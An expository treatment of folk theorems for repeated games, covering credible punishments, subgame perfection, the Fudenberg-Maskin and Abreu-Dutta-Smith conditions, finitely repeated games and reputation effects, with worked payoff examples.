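The folk theorem gets its name because game theorists knew the basic result long before anyone wrote it down precisely. It circulated in the 1950s, and nobody knows for certain who thought of it first. In 1959 Robert Aumann published a related theorem, for repeated games without discounting, about outcomes that no player or group of players could gain by deviating from.

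Written versions followed in the 1970s. James Friedman dealt with discounted games in 1971, using a milder threat. Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, studied players who do not discount. In 1986 Fudenberg and Maskin stated the Nash version with discounting as a classical result and proved it in a paragraph, then turned to the harder question of whether the punishers would carry out their threat.

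Forges and colleagues describe the theme of the theorem as "repetition leads to cooperation", but this overstates the theorem. Permanent finking is an equilibrium at every discount factor. When δ is at least 1/2, so is the plan in which one suspect exploits the other, leaving her no better off than if both always finked. Roger Myerson suggested calling it a "general feasibility theorem" instead, which is more accurate.

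Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, prove a version of the folk theorem for games in which the players are companies whose language models tell large numbers of clients what to do. If the companies are patient enough, an ε-equilibrium can come arbitrarily close to any feasible payoff profile that gives each company more than its minmax payoff, even though the companies can't see which company advised their clients' opponents.

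## Can the punishments be made credible?

A threat can deter someone in a Nash equilibrium even if nobody would want to carry it out. Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of $3 a unit. The price is $15 minus $1 for each unit the two firms produce, with a minimum of zero. If one firm produces 12 units, the price is at most $3, so the other firm can do no better than produce nothing and earn nothing. Each firm's minmax payoff is therefore 0. By the Nash folk theorem, patient firms can sustain any agreement that gives both a profit, because each threatens to produce 12 units forever if the other breaks it. But a firm that carried out this threat would never make a profit again either, and its rival might reasonably expect it to give up.

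*Subgame-perfect equilibrium* rules out such threats. It requires the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that never occur if everyone follows their strategy. With discounting, it is enough to check that no player can gain, after any history, by departing from her strategy for one period and then returning to it. If nobody can, then nobody can gain from a longer series of departures either. Very late departures barely affect the discounted payoff, so a profitable series would still be profitable if it were cut off after some finite number of periods. But the player could then drop the last departure without losing anything, then the one before it, and so on until none were left, so the series could not have been profitable.

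Tit-for-tat fails this test in the Prisoner's Dilemma at almost every discount factor. Suppose both suspects have been quiet and she finks once. Under tit-for-tat, he finks in the next period while she is quiet, and they keep alternating. His payoffs are 3, 0, 3, 0, ..., with a discounted average of 3/(1 + δ). If he stayed quiet instead, both would stay quiet for ever and he would average 2, so he prefers not to retaliate whenever δ is above 1/2. Tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium at every δ of at least 1/2, but subgame perfect only at δ = 1/2.

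### Going back to an equilibrium of the stage game

Permanent finking is a credible threat because both suspects fink in the only equilibrium of the stage game. If one suspect expects the other to fink in every period regardless, she can do no better than fink in every period too. Friedman's theorem of 1971 uses this milder kind of threat. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible payoff profile that gives every player more than some stage-game equilibrium does. They do so in a subgame-perfect equilibrium by playing that stage-game equilibrium forever after any deviation.

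The patience formula from the previous section still applies, with the stage-game equilibrium payoff in place of the minmax payoff. *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives a single threshold for all players, δ ≥ M/(M + m). Here M is the most any player can gain in one period by deviating, and m is the least any player would lose per period afterwards.

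In the only equilibrium of the two firms' stage game, each produces 4 units and earns $16. If they share the monopoly output and produce 3 units each, each earns $18. A firm that departs from this does best by producing 4.5 units, which earns it $20.25. So the gain from departing, M, is $2.25, the loss in each later period, m, is $2, and the firms can sustain the monopoly price if the discount factor δ is at least 0.53.

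Friedman's theorem does not cover every payoff above the minmax payoffs. Suppose one firm is the market leader and produces 6 units, and the other produces its best reply, 3. The leader earns $18 and the follower $9. Both payoffs are well above the minmax payoff of 0, but the follower would earn more if the firms went back to the stage-game equilibrium, so threatening to do so would not deter it. Fudenberg and Maskin use this kind of outcome, called a Stackelberg outcome, to show how much the theorem leaves out.

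When the stage game has several equilibria, the players can punish a player who deviates by switching to the equilibrium that is worst for that player. In chicken, if a driver breaks an agreement, she yields and the other driver goes straight in every later period. This is an equilibrium of the stage game, and it holds her to her minmax payoff of 1. The punisher gets 3, so he is willing to continue.

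### Punishing the punishers

The next game, also from Fudenberg and Maskin, is one where Friedman's theorem achieves nothing:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| D | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

C is better than D for each player whatever the other does, so both play C in the only equilibrium, and no feasible payoff profile gives either player more than 1. Each player's harshest punishment is to play D. The victim's best reply is C, which gives the victim 0 and the punisher −2, so each player's minmax payoff is 0. A folk theorem for subgame-perfect equilibrium would have to cover every feasible payoff profile above (0, 0), including (1/2, 1/2). The players can reach that profile if a public draw selects C for both with probability 3/4 and D for both with probability 1/4. When the draw selects D, each player could gain 1 by playing C.

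Aumann and Shapley, and separately Rubinstein, proved folk theorems for subgame-perfect equilibrium when players do not discount. If players care only about their long-run average payoff, requiring punishments to be credible does not rule out any Nash equilibrium payoffs. When a player departs from the agreement, the others punish her for long enough to wipe out her gain, and then everyone goes back to the agreement. The punishers may lose a great deal in the meantime, but a finite number of bad periods does not change a long-run average.

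Rubinstein also considered players who notice such losses. Under his *overtaking* criterion, a player prefers one stream of payoffs to another if its running total eventually stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. Punishers then need a reason to punish, so the others threaten to punish anyone who refuses, as well as anyone who refuses to take part in that second punishment, and so on without end.

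For the agreement on (1/2, 1/2), we can work out how long each punishment in the chain must be. Someone who departs gains 1 and then loses 1/2 for each period of punishment, so 3 periods are enough to deter her. Her punisher would get −2 in each of those periods, and could get 1 by playing C in the first of them instead. To deter him, the next punishment must last 17 periods without discounting. Here are the lengths with and without discounting:

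| A punishment for… | No discounting | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| departing from the agreement | 3 periods | 3 periods |
| refusing to carry out the first punishment | 17 | 18 |
| refusing to carry out the second | 87 | 187 |
| refusing to carry out the third | 437 | no length is enough |

Without discounting, each punishment must be about five times as long as the one before it, which is feasible because every length in the chain is finite. With discounting, a very long punishment is not much worse than a fairly long one, since its last periods carry almost no weight. At δ = 0.99, a player who carried out the third punishment would get −2 in each of 187 periods, and his average payoff would be −1.62 even counting the good periods afterwards. He can always average at least 0 by playing C in every period, so no threat could make him carry it out. Fudenberg and Maskin show that greater patience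 makes more levels of the chain credible, but never all of them at any δ below 1, because each further level requires a higher δ and these requirements approach 1.

The chain of punishments grows because the punisher suffers more than the victim. To keep him punishing, the threat against him must be harsher than the punishment he is carrying out, and whoever carries out that threat suffers even more.

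### Two players who punish each other

Fudenberg and Maskin avoid the chain by making both players suffer the same punishment, whoever departed. For two players, their strategies are:

1. Both players take the agreed actions.
2. If either departs, both play their minmax strategies against each other for T periods.
3. If either departs during those T periods, the T periods start again from the beginning.
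4. After T periods without a departure, both go back to the agreed actions.

Measure each player's payoffs from her minmax payoff, so that the floor is 0. Let v be a player's payoff from the agreed actions, b the highest payoff she can get in any single period, and w what she gets in a period when both use their minmax strategies. Her average payoff from the start of a punishment is

P = (1 − δᵀ)w + δᵀv.

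The strategies are subgame perfect if, for each player, v > (1 − δ)b + δP and P > 0.

The first condition deters a player from breaking the agreement, since she would get at most b once and then P. The second gives her a reason to go through with the punishment. Her opponent is using a minmax strategy, so if she departs from the punishment she gets at most 0 in that period, and then the punishment starts again. Departing would therefore give her at most δP, which is less than P. This holds whether or not she broke the agreement, so no separate threat is needed against a player who refuses to punish.

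A longer punishment lowers P, which makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. But if δ is close to 1, each extra period lowers P only a little. The players can therefore lengthen the punishment until the first condition just holds, with P still close to v and so above 0. This is why the theorem covers every feasible profile that gives both players more than their minmax payoffs.

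In the game with C and D, one period of punishment is enough to sustain the agreement on (1/2, 1/2). Both players play D once and then return to the agreement, so the punishment payoff is P = −(1 − δ) + δ/2. A player who plays C instead gets 0 now and P from the next period on. She faces the same choice when the public draw selects D during normal play, because playing D gives her −1 now and 1/2 on average afterwards. She gains from neither deviation if P is at least 0, which requires δ ≥ 2/3. The chain of punishments failed in this game even at δ = 0.99.

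The two firms can now sustain the Stackelberg outcome as well. If either departs from it, both produce 12 units for one period. The price falls to zero and each loses $36, after which the leader returns to 6 units and the follower to 3. The leader could gain at most $2.25 by departing, but would earn $54 less in the next period. During the price war, a firm could avoid its loss by producing nothing, but the war would then last another period. The leader is willing to accept the loss if δ is at least 2/3, and the follower, who earns less after the war, if δ is at least 0.8.

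Both firms would be better off if they agreed to skip the price war and carry on as before. Subgame perfection does not address this objection, because it requires only that no player can gain by changing her own strategy alone. If the firms expected to call off every price war, the threat of one would not deter either of them.

Dilip Abreu introduced the idea of a punishment that does not depend on what happened before a player deviated. He showed that players can sustain any subgame-perfect outcome by threatening each player with the subgame-perfect equilibrium that is worst for her. If that equilibrium gives each player exactly her minmax payoff, the threat is as harsh as the permanent punishment in the Nash folk theorem, so every Nash equilibrium payoff profile is also a subgame-perfect one.

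The sets of Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium payoffs can be identical well before the players are almost perfectly patient. *Nash and perfect equilibria of discounted repeated games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1990) gives conditions under which they are identical at every δ above a calculable threshold. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they are identical at every δ, because permanent finking gives both suspects their minmax payoff. In the game with C and D, they are identical once δ reaches 1/2. Both players play D for one period and then follow an agreement that gives each an average payoff of (1 − δ)/δ, and any departure restarts the sequence. Each player's average payoff over the whole sequence is exactly 0, and neither can gain by departing.

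### Three players with the same payoffs

Mutual punishment can fail with three players, because it may be impossible to hold all of them to their minmax payoffs at once. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example, the folk theorem for subgame-perfect equilibrium fails too. Three friends each choose one of two cafés. If all three choose the same café, each gets 1, and otherwise each gets 0. If two of them go to different cafés, the third gets 0 whatever he does, so everyone's minmax payoff is 0. By the Nash folk theorem, patient friends therefore have a Nash equilibrium in which each averages, for example, 0.1. But no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them less than 1/4 at any discount factor below 1.

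The proof has two steps. First, whatever the friends plan for a given period, at least one of them can get 1/4 or more in that period. Each friend goes to the first café with some probability, and at least two of these three probabilities must be on the same side of 1/2. If two friends each go to the first café with probability 1/2 or more, the third can go there too and meet them both with probability at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If two friends each go there with probability 1/2 or less, the third can do the same at the second café.

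Second, let x be the lowest average payoff that any subgame-perfect equilibrium gives. It is the same for all three friends, because they always get the same payoffs. In the first period of this worst equilibrium, one of them can get at least 1/4 by departing. Play from the second period on is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so it gives him at least x. For him not to gain by departing, we need x ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δx, which simplifies to x ≥ 1/4. If no equilibrium gives exactly x, the same argument works for equilibria whose payoffs are as close to x as we like.

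Suppose two friends punish the third by going to different cafés. The third must choose one of the cafés, so one punisher is alone. She could join the other two and get 1 at once. To keep her away, the others would have to promise her a later reward or threaten her with something worse. But any payoff they give her also goes to the friend she is punishing.

If each friend chooses at random with equal probability, each gets 1/4, and this is an equilibrium of the stage game. By Friedman's theorem, patient friends can sustain any payoff between 1/4 and 1. Players who care only about their long-run averages can sustain any payoff from 0 to 1. So as δ approaches 1, the set of subgame-perfect payoffs does not approach the set without discounting.

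### Rewarding the punishers

Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem for three or more players requires *full dimensionality*, which means that the set of feasible payoff profiles has as many dimensions as there are players. With two players the set would need area, like the parallelogram of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and with three it needs volume. The three friends' payoffs are always equal, so their feasible profiles all lie on a line and fail this condition.

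Full dimensionality lets the players raise or lower one person's payoff without moving the others' payoffs in step. Again measure payoffs from the minmax payoffs, and let the agreement give player i a payoff of vᵢ. Choose a second profile that gives each player a little less, v′ᵢ, but still more than 0. For each player j, there is then a feasible profile that gives j exactly v′ⱼ and gives every other player i a bonus, v′ᵢ + ε, for some small ε. The strategies have three phases:

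1. Everyone takes the agreed actions.
2. If player j departs, the others hold her to her minmax payoff for Tⱼ periods.
3. After that, everyone plays the profile that gives v′ⱼ to player j and a bonus to the rest, for ever.

If a player k deviates in the second or third phase, the second phase starts again with k as the player being punished. The length Tⱼ must be large enough that (1 + Tⱼ)v′ⱼ is more than bⱼ, the most j can get in one period.

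A patient player does not break the agreement, because she would get at most bⱼ once and then nothing for Tⱼ periods, which is less than she would get by keeping to it over the same 1 + Tⱼ periods. Her payoff afterwards would also be lower. Players do not depart in the third phase for the same reason. In the second phase, the player being punished can get at most 0 by departing, and this only postpones the end of her punishment.

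A punisher might lose a lot by doing her part. Suppose she loses 3 a period for five periods, at most 15 in total, and the bonus is 0.1 a period. If she refuses to punish, she becomes the next victim and never gets the bonus, even after her own punishment ends. A bonus of 0.1 in every period is worth about 10 today at δ = 0.99 and about 100 at δ = 0.999. A patient enough player therefore prefers to punish, however small the bonus and however large the loss. The chain of ever longer punishments does not arise, because the length of a punishment depends only on who the victim is.

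The published proof contains a small error, because the second profile may not exist. If the agreement lies on the lower edge of the feasible set, no feasible profile gives every player a little less. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, credit Peter Sorensen with noticing the error and repair the proof by using a separate profile for each player who departs. Each profile mixes a little of the worst feasible profile for that player into the agreement.

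### Punishers whose coin tosses nobody sees

The arguments so far rely on everyone being able to see whether a punisher has done her part. This may not hold when she has to randomise. Suppose a punisher is meant to choose between two actions with equal probability, and one gives her a payoff 1 higher than the other. The others see which action she took, but not the probabilities she used. She would always take the action with the higher payoff and claim she had chosen it at random. The victim would then face a predictable opponent and could get more than her minmax payoff.

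Ruling out randomised punishments often raises the floor, so the theorem would cover fewer payoffs. Fudenberg and Maskin keep them by making the punisher indifferent between the actions she randomises over. They adjust her payoff in the third phase according to the actions the others saw her take in the second, so that every action she is meant to use gives her the same overall payoff.

In the example, suppose that δ = 0.99 and the punishment lasts five periods. If the punisher takes the better-paid action in the first period, she gains 1. To cancel this gain, the players lower her payoff by 0.0105 in every period of the third phase, which begins five periods later. If she takes that action in all five periods, they lower it by about 0.05 per period instead. With these reductions, she is indifferent between the two actions, so she is willing to toss the coin. As δ approaches 1, the reductions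 shrink towards 0, because a tiny change in a payoff that lasts for ever can offset a few one-time gains. For δ close enough to 1, they are smaller than the bonus of ε, so the punisher still prefers punishing to refusing. If she takes an action that she was never meant to use, everyone sees it, and she becomes the next victim.

The two-player case has no third phase, so the proof uses chance instead. When a punisher takes an action that lowers their own payoff, this creates a small probability that both players will stop punishing each other and switch to an equilibrium of the stage game.

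Fudenberg and Maskin pointed out in 1991 that the problem does not arise for players who care only about long-run averages. A gain in finitely many periods does not change the average, so these players have no motive to depart from the prescribed probabilities.

Making a punisher exactly indifferent requires knowing her exact discount factor. If she were slightly less patient than the others thought, the later deduction would matter less to her than the immediate gain, and she would always take the better-paid action. More generally, *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) lists the need for common knowledge of the exact discount factor among the consequences of discounting that theorists often find undesirable.

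### Players with equivalent payoffs

Full dimensionality is sufficient for the theorem but not necessary. Suppose that three players' payoffs always add up to 3. The feasible payoff profiles then lie on a two-dimensional plane, so full dimensionality fails, but the players can still punish each other credibly. If they have agreed on (1, 1, 1), they can switch to (0.8, 1.1, 1.1) after the first player deviates, (1.1, 0.8, 1.1) after the second does, and (1.1, 1.1, 0.8) after the third does. Each player does worst after her own deviation, so she would rather help punish someone else than deviate and be punished herself.

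Abreu, Dutta and Smith showed that the players can find such profiles whenever no two of them have *equivalent* payoffs. Players i and j have equivalent payoffs if uᵢ = c + d·uⱼ in every outcome, for some number c and some positive number d. The two players then rank all lotteries over outcomes in the same way. The condition has to exclude equivalent payoffs, not only identical ones, because changing the units of a player's payoffs does not change her incentives.

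The condition concerns pairs of players because an equilibrium has to deter only one departure at a time, so at any moment there is at most one victim and one punisher who might refuse. It is enough that the punisher's payoff can rise when the victim's falls. Full dimensionality also lets the players set everyone's punishment separately and simultaneously, which Abreu and colleagues call a luxury the proof can do without.

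Their strategies also use punishments of random length. The players minmax the victim for one period, and after each period a public draw continues the punishment with probability q. Otherwise they move on to the victim's profile for the rest of the game. The punishment lasts 1/(1 − q) periods on average, and the victim's payoff from that profile, multiplied by 1 + 1/(1 − q), must exceed the most she can get in a single period.

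When the others cannot see a punisher's probabilities, the players need to adjust the later payoffs of only some punishers. If a punisher's payoffs are exactly opposed to the victim's, whatever hurts the victim most is also best for the punisher, so she is willing to use her minmax strategy without an adjustment.

The condition is close to the weakest possible. Abreu and colleagues prove that if the folk theorem holds, the players must be able to hold any group of players with equivalent payoffs to their lowest individually rational payoffs at the same time. The three friends fail this requirement. Any two of them can be held to 0 together if they go to one café and the third goes to the other, but the third can then join them. This problem never arises in a two-player game because the players can always minmax each other, so the two-player theorem needs no condition on the payoffs, even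 when both players want the same thing.

Wen (1994), in *The "Folk Theorem" for Repeated Games with Complete Information*, dealt with the games that remain by raising the floor. A player's *effective minmax payoff* is

min over α of [ max over j in N(i) of max over α′ⱼ of Uᵢ(α′ⱼ, α₋ⱼ) ],

where α is a list of strategies for all the players and N(i) is the group of players whose payoffs are equivalent to player i's, including i herself. For the ordinary minmax payoff, only player i replies to what the others are doing. Here the others must also allow for a reply by anyone who shares her interests, and the reply that helps her most is the one that counts. The three friends all share the same interests. Whatever they plan, one of them can secure 1/4 for all, and if each chooses at random with equal probability, none can secure more. Their effective minmax payoff is therefore 1/4, which is the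 lowest payoff that the proof above allowed.

No subgame-perfect equilibrium gives a player less than her effective minmax payoff, at any discount factor. By Wen's theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain every feasible payoff profile that gives each of them more. Benoît and Krishna use the effective minmax payoff in all their results because it makes them most general. It equals the ordinary minmax payoff if no two players have equivalent payoffs, since each group N(i) then has only one member.

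The effective minmax payoff is not always higher than the ordinary one when players share interests. Suppose the two lovers in the duenna example care only about meeting, so their payoffs are identical. If both go to the cottage while the duenna watches it, neither can bring about a meeting by moving alone. Their effective minmax payoff is therefore 0, the same as their ordinary one.

A game from Yoon (2003), in *The effective minimax value of asynchronously repeated games*, shows how the two floors are related for two players. Both players always get the same payoff:

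| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 3 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 0 |

If the column player chooses R, the row player can get no more than 1, so the row player's ordinary minmax payoff is 1. The column player's is 2, because the column player can get 2 by choosing L even if the row player chooses D. The effective minmax payoff is 2 for both, since even at D and R the column player can raise both payoffs to 2 by switching to L. Using the effective minmax payoff rules out no payoffs that the ordinary ones allow. The players always get the same payoff, so any profile that gives the column player more than 2 also gives the row player more than 2.

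The argument assumes that both players can change their actions in every period. Yoon studies games in which some players cannot do so in some periods, as when two firms revise their prices in alternate months. If the players in this table take turns, their effective minmax payoff rises to 3, the most that either can get. Starting from D and R, the row player can switch to U, knowing that the column player will want to answer with L at the next opportunity. Roger Lagunoff and Akihiko Matsui had already shown that when all players have identical payoffs and only one can move at a time, patient players can reach only the best outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. If no two players have equivalent payoffs, the order of moves makes no difference, and the folk theorem holds with the ordinary minmax payoffs as the lower bound.

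## What if the game, or some of its players, do not last?

In an endless game, a player who breaks an agreement can always be punished in later rounds. Suppose instead that the two suspects know they will play exactly 100 rounds. Nothing they do in round 100 can affect a later payoff, so both fink, whatever has happened before. Knowing this, they have no reason to stay quiet in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Both therefore fink in every round, and each gets the minmax payoff of 1 each time.

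Empty threats cannot keep the suspects quiet in the 100-round game. If a Nash equilibrium had rounds in which either suspect might stay quiet, a suspect who might do so in the last of those rounds would gain 1 by finking instead. She would lose nothing later, because the equilibrium gives her 1 in each remaining round and she can secure that by finking. Finking throughout is therefore the only Nash equilibrium outcome.

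The argument determines what the suspects actually do, but not what they would do in situations that never arise. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* notes that if one player always finks, a best reply is to fink until that player has stayed quiet ten times, and to stay quiet from then on. The second part makes no difference because the other player never stays quiet. Always finking is also not a dominant strategy. Against a partner who plays tit-for-tat, it earns 3 + 99 = 102, while staying quiet until the last round earns 2 × 99 + 3 = 201.

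It matters that the suspects know when the game will end. If each round is followed by another with probability δ, players who don't otherwise discount treat δ as a discount factor, and silence is possible whenever δ is at least 1/2. But a game without a last round can also unravel. Benoît and Krishna describe a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets −3. The discount factor starts high and falls towards 1/2 as the game goes on. Late in the game, defecting gains 3, while all future cooperation is worth only about 2, so cooperation must eventually stop, and then it unravels back to the first round. If defecting against a cooperator gave 4 instead of 5, the gain would be only 2, and sufficiently patient players could reach any feasible, individually rational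 payoffs. Benoît and Krishna conclude that the important question for both finite and infinite games is whether the late part of the game contains a strong enough threat.

### Two equilibria to choose between

A finite game can contain such a threat if its stage game has more than one equilibrium. Suppose that each suspect has a third action, Spite, which gives 0 to whoever chooses it and −1 to a partner who doesn't choose it too:

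| | Quiet | Fink | Spite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | −1, 0 |
| Fink | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Spite | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Both suspects finking is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Spite. Suppose the suspects play three rounds without discounting. They plan to stay quiet twice and then fink, but if either departs from the plan, both choose Spite in every remaining round. A suspect who finks in round 2 gets 3 and then 0, the same total as the 2 and then 1 she would get by keeping to the plan. Finking in round 1 gives her 3 in total instead of 5. The threat is credible because neither suspect can gain by abandoning Spite alone.

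With 100 rounds, the same plan gives each suspect an average of 1.99. If they discount future payoffs, one final round of finking is not enough, because the loss of 1 comes a round later than the gain of 1. Two final rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.62, the same condition as for two periods of punishment in the endless game.

The suspects can also sustain worse outcomes than mutual finking. Suppose he finks and she stays quiet in three of every four rounds, and both stay quiet in the fourth. She averages about 0.5, but she keeps to the plan because deviating would give her 0 from the next round on.

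Benoît and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved a folk theorem for subgame-perfect equilibrium in such games. If every player has at least two different stage-game equilibrium payoffs, players in a long enough game can come as close as they like to any feasible, individually rational payoff profile. With three or more players, the theorem also needs full dimensionality or a similar condition. The players end the game by cycling through each player's best and worst stage-game equilibria. If someone deviates shortly before this ending, everyone plays that player's worst equilibrium throughout it instead. Repeating the cycle enough times makes the loss outweigh any gain from deviating.

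In earlier rounds, the players use the same punishments as in an endless game, with rewards for those who carry them out. The ending only has to stop the game from unravelling. It stays the same length however long the whole game is, so in a long game it hardly affects average payoffs.

Not every player needs two equilibrium payoffs in the stage game itself. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith, 1995) gives an example with three players, in which player 3 gets 3 in some stage-game equilibria and 2 in others, while players 1 and 2 always get 2. The threat of the worse equilibrium can make player 3 act against its short-term interest for several rounds just before the end. Meanwhile, the other two are in effect playing a different game, whose only equilibrium gives player 2 a payoff of 1. The players can then threaten player 2 with this outcome,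 and make both 2 and 3 take actions that hold player 1 to 0. Without discounting, player 2 has more than one possible subgame-perfect payoff once the game lasts five rounds, and player 1 does once it lasts nineteen.

Smith proves that the folk theorem holds if this process eventually reaches every player. Any player it cannot reach gets the same payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, however long the game. For games that fail Smith's condition, *A complete folk theorem for finitely repeated games* (2020) describes the payoffs that pure-strategy subgame-perfect equilibria approach as the number of rounds grows.

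### Threats that nobody would carry out

Nash equilibrium requires less, because the players can threaten to hold someone to her minmax payoff whether or not they would want to do so. In 1987 Benoît and Krishna showed that the finite folk theorem then holds if, for each player, some stage-game equilibrium gives her more than her minmax payoff. González-Díaz, in a talk also called *Finitely Repeated Games*, uses an example with these payoffs:

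| | Give | Take | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give | 0, 0 | 1, 9 | 0, 0 |
| Take | 9, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Punish | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Take is each player's best action whatever the other does, so in the only equilibrium of a single round both choose Take and each gets 2. Therefore, in any subgame-perfect equilibrium of a finitely repeated game, each player gets 2 per round. But each player's minmax payoff is 1, because the other can choose Punish.

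Suppose the game lasts three rounds. The row player takes and the column player gives in round 1, they swap roles in round 2, and both take in round 3. Each player gets 12 in total, twice as much as by playing the equilibrium in every round. If either deviates, the other holds the deviator to 1 in every later round. The row player could take in round 2 and get 2 instead of 1, but would then get 1 instead of 2 in round 3, and so would gain nothing overall. The column player would gain 1 by taking in round 1, but would lose far more later. With more rounds of alternation, each player's average payoff approaches 5. The threat is not credible, because a player who punishes someone who takes gets 0 and could get 2 by taking as well.

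This example also refutes a remark in Smith's paper that the condition for subgame-perfect equilibrium applies to Nash equilibrium too. The stage game has only one equilibrium, so it does not meet Smith's condition, but the Nash folk theorem holds. The Prisoner's Dilemma fails both the subgame-perfect and the Nash conditions because its only equilibrium gives the suspects exactly their minmax payoffs.

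González-Díaz weakens the 1987 condition with step-by-step reasoning like Smith's. In a three-player game where every minmax payoff is 0, the only stage-game equilibrium gives the players 0, 0 and 3. Player 3 has 3 to lose, so the others can use threats to make player 3 take an action that lets player 2 earn 3. They can then threaten player 2 as well, and players 2 and 3 together can give player 1 something to lose.

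### A small chance of an unusual opponent

People in experiments often cooperate for a while in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known end. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that this can be rational if players are unsure about each other's options, motives or behavior. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a suspect is an unusual type who stays quiet until somebody finks and then finks for ever. Otherwise she has the usual payoffs. Only she knows her type.

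Fudenberg and Maskin use a simple comparison to show how much difference this makes. Suppose that an ordinary suspect has v rounds left, counting the present one, and nobody has finked yet. If she finks now, she gets at most 3 and then 1 per round, or v + 2 in total. If she stays quiet until her partner finks, she gets 2v if he is unusual. If he is ordinary, the worst that can happen is that he finks at once, which gives her 0 and then 1 per round, or v − 1. Her expected total is therefore at least

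0.01 × 2v + 0.99 × (v − 1) = 1.01v − 0.99,

which is more than v + 2 when v is at least 300. So in a game of 10,000 rounds, ordinary suspects stay quiet for at least the first 9,701, although each is 99 per cent sure that the other is ordinary too.

This method covers only payoff profiles that give every player more than a stage-game equilibrium does. Fudenberg and Maskin's main theorem on finite games covers every feasible profile that gives two players more than their minmax payoffs. Take the two firms whose stage-game equilibrium gives each a profit of $16, and suppose that they want the leader to produce 6 units and the follower 3, for profits of $18 and $9. If each firm has a 1 per cent chance of being unusual, they can divide the game into three parts:

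1. In all but the last 226 rounds, they produce 6 and 3, and punish any departure with a one-round price war in which both produce 12. These are Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player strategies for endless games.
2. In the next round they do the same, but nobody responds to a departure immediately.
3. In the last 225 rounds, both produce 4 units, the stage-game equilibrium. The exception is an unusual firm whose rival departed in the second part, which produces 12 units until the end.

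In the second part, the most a firm can gain by deviating is $36, which it saves by skipping a price war. But there is a 1 per cent chance that its rival is unusual and will then hold its profit to zero instead of $16 in each of the last 225 rounds. The expected loss is $0.16 × 225 = $36, so the firm gains nothing. The last two parts take 226 rounds however long the game is, so in a long enough game the average profits come close to $18 and $9.

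If its rival departs in the second part, an ordinary firm produces 4 units in every later round because it concludes that the rival is unusual and will produce 4 as well. Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge that the theorem fails if players instead take the rival to be ordinary. They make the firm's conclusion reasonable by supposing that unusual players occasionally make mistakes in the second part and ordinary players never do, so a departure reveals an unusual player.

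Fudenberg and Maskin design a different unusual type for each outcome, and that type follows the agreement it helps to sustain. In this sense, the choice of type selects the outcome. They suggest that one could argue for or against an outcome by asking how plausible its type is.

Benoît and Krishna call this hope mistaken, because they can support every outcome with a single type, a player who doesn't care what happens and will therefore carry out any punishment. Even a small chance of meeting such a player gives the others reason to fear punishment near the end of the game, which is enough to sustain any of the usual agreements in earlier rounds. Since the players need to be uncertain about each other only near the end, Benoît and Krishna suggest that the theorem allows for "senility" more than for irrationality. So an outcome cannot be ruled out just because the type Fudenberg and Maskin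 built for it seems far-fetched. Particular assumptions about types can still narrow the predictions, especially when only one player stays in the game for long.

### One player who stays and many who pass through

A shop may serve thousands of customers who each visit once. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) studies games in which a long-lived player meets a series of newcomers. Each newcomer plays one round, knows what happened in all earlier rounds, and cares only about the present one, so newcomers always choose a best reply to what they expect the long-lived player to do.

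In the Prisoner's Dilemma every newcomer finks, so the long-lived player finks too. The players can cooperate if the newcomer moves first and the long-lived player then responds. Newcomers cooperate because she would otherwise punish them immediately, and she cooperates because she wants later newcomers to trust her. Economists have used this idea to explain employment relationships and manufacturers' reputations for quality.

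Newcomers can be less dangerous than long-lived opponents, because they will not hurt themselves to punish someone. In this game, the long-lived player chooses the row:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0, 2 | 2, 3 | −2, −1 |
| D | −1, 2 | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |

A long-lived opponent could hold her to −2 by choosing R. But a newcomer does better with L than with R whatever she does, so no newcomer chooses R. The worst she can face from a newcomer is L, and her best reply is U, so newcomers can hold her to 0 but no lower.

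The newcomers can punish her only with her help. L is a newcomer's best reply only if she plays D at least half the time, since otherwise M is better. She therefore averages at most −0.5 per round during the punishment, although she could get 0 by playing U. She accepts this if she is patient enough, because the punishment restarts whenever she departs from it, and better rounds follow it.

Newcomers can also lower the most that she can get:

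| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, −100 |
| D | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |

She does best by playing U and D with equal probability. L is then a best reply for the newcomer, and she gets 4 or 2 with equal probability, for an average of 3. If everyone could see the probabilities she used, she could achieve this average if she were patient. But if they see only her actions, her average payoff cannot exceed 2, however patient she is.

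To see why, let V be the highest average payoff she gets in any equilibrium. If there is no chance that the first newcomer plays L, she gets at most 1 in the first round. If there is some chance, the newcomer must expect D at least half the time, so she must be willing to play D, which gives her at most 2 in that round. In both cases her average payoff is at most 2(1 − δ) + δV. So V ≤ 2(1 − δ) + δV, which simplifies to V ≤ 2. (As with the three friends, the argument also works if no equilibrium gives exactly V.)

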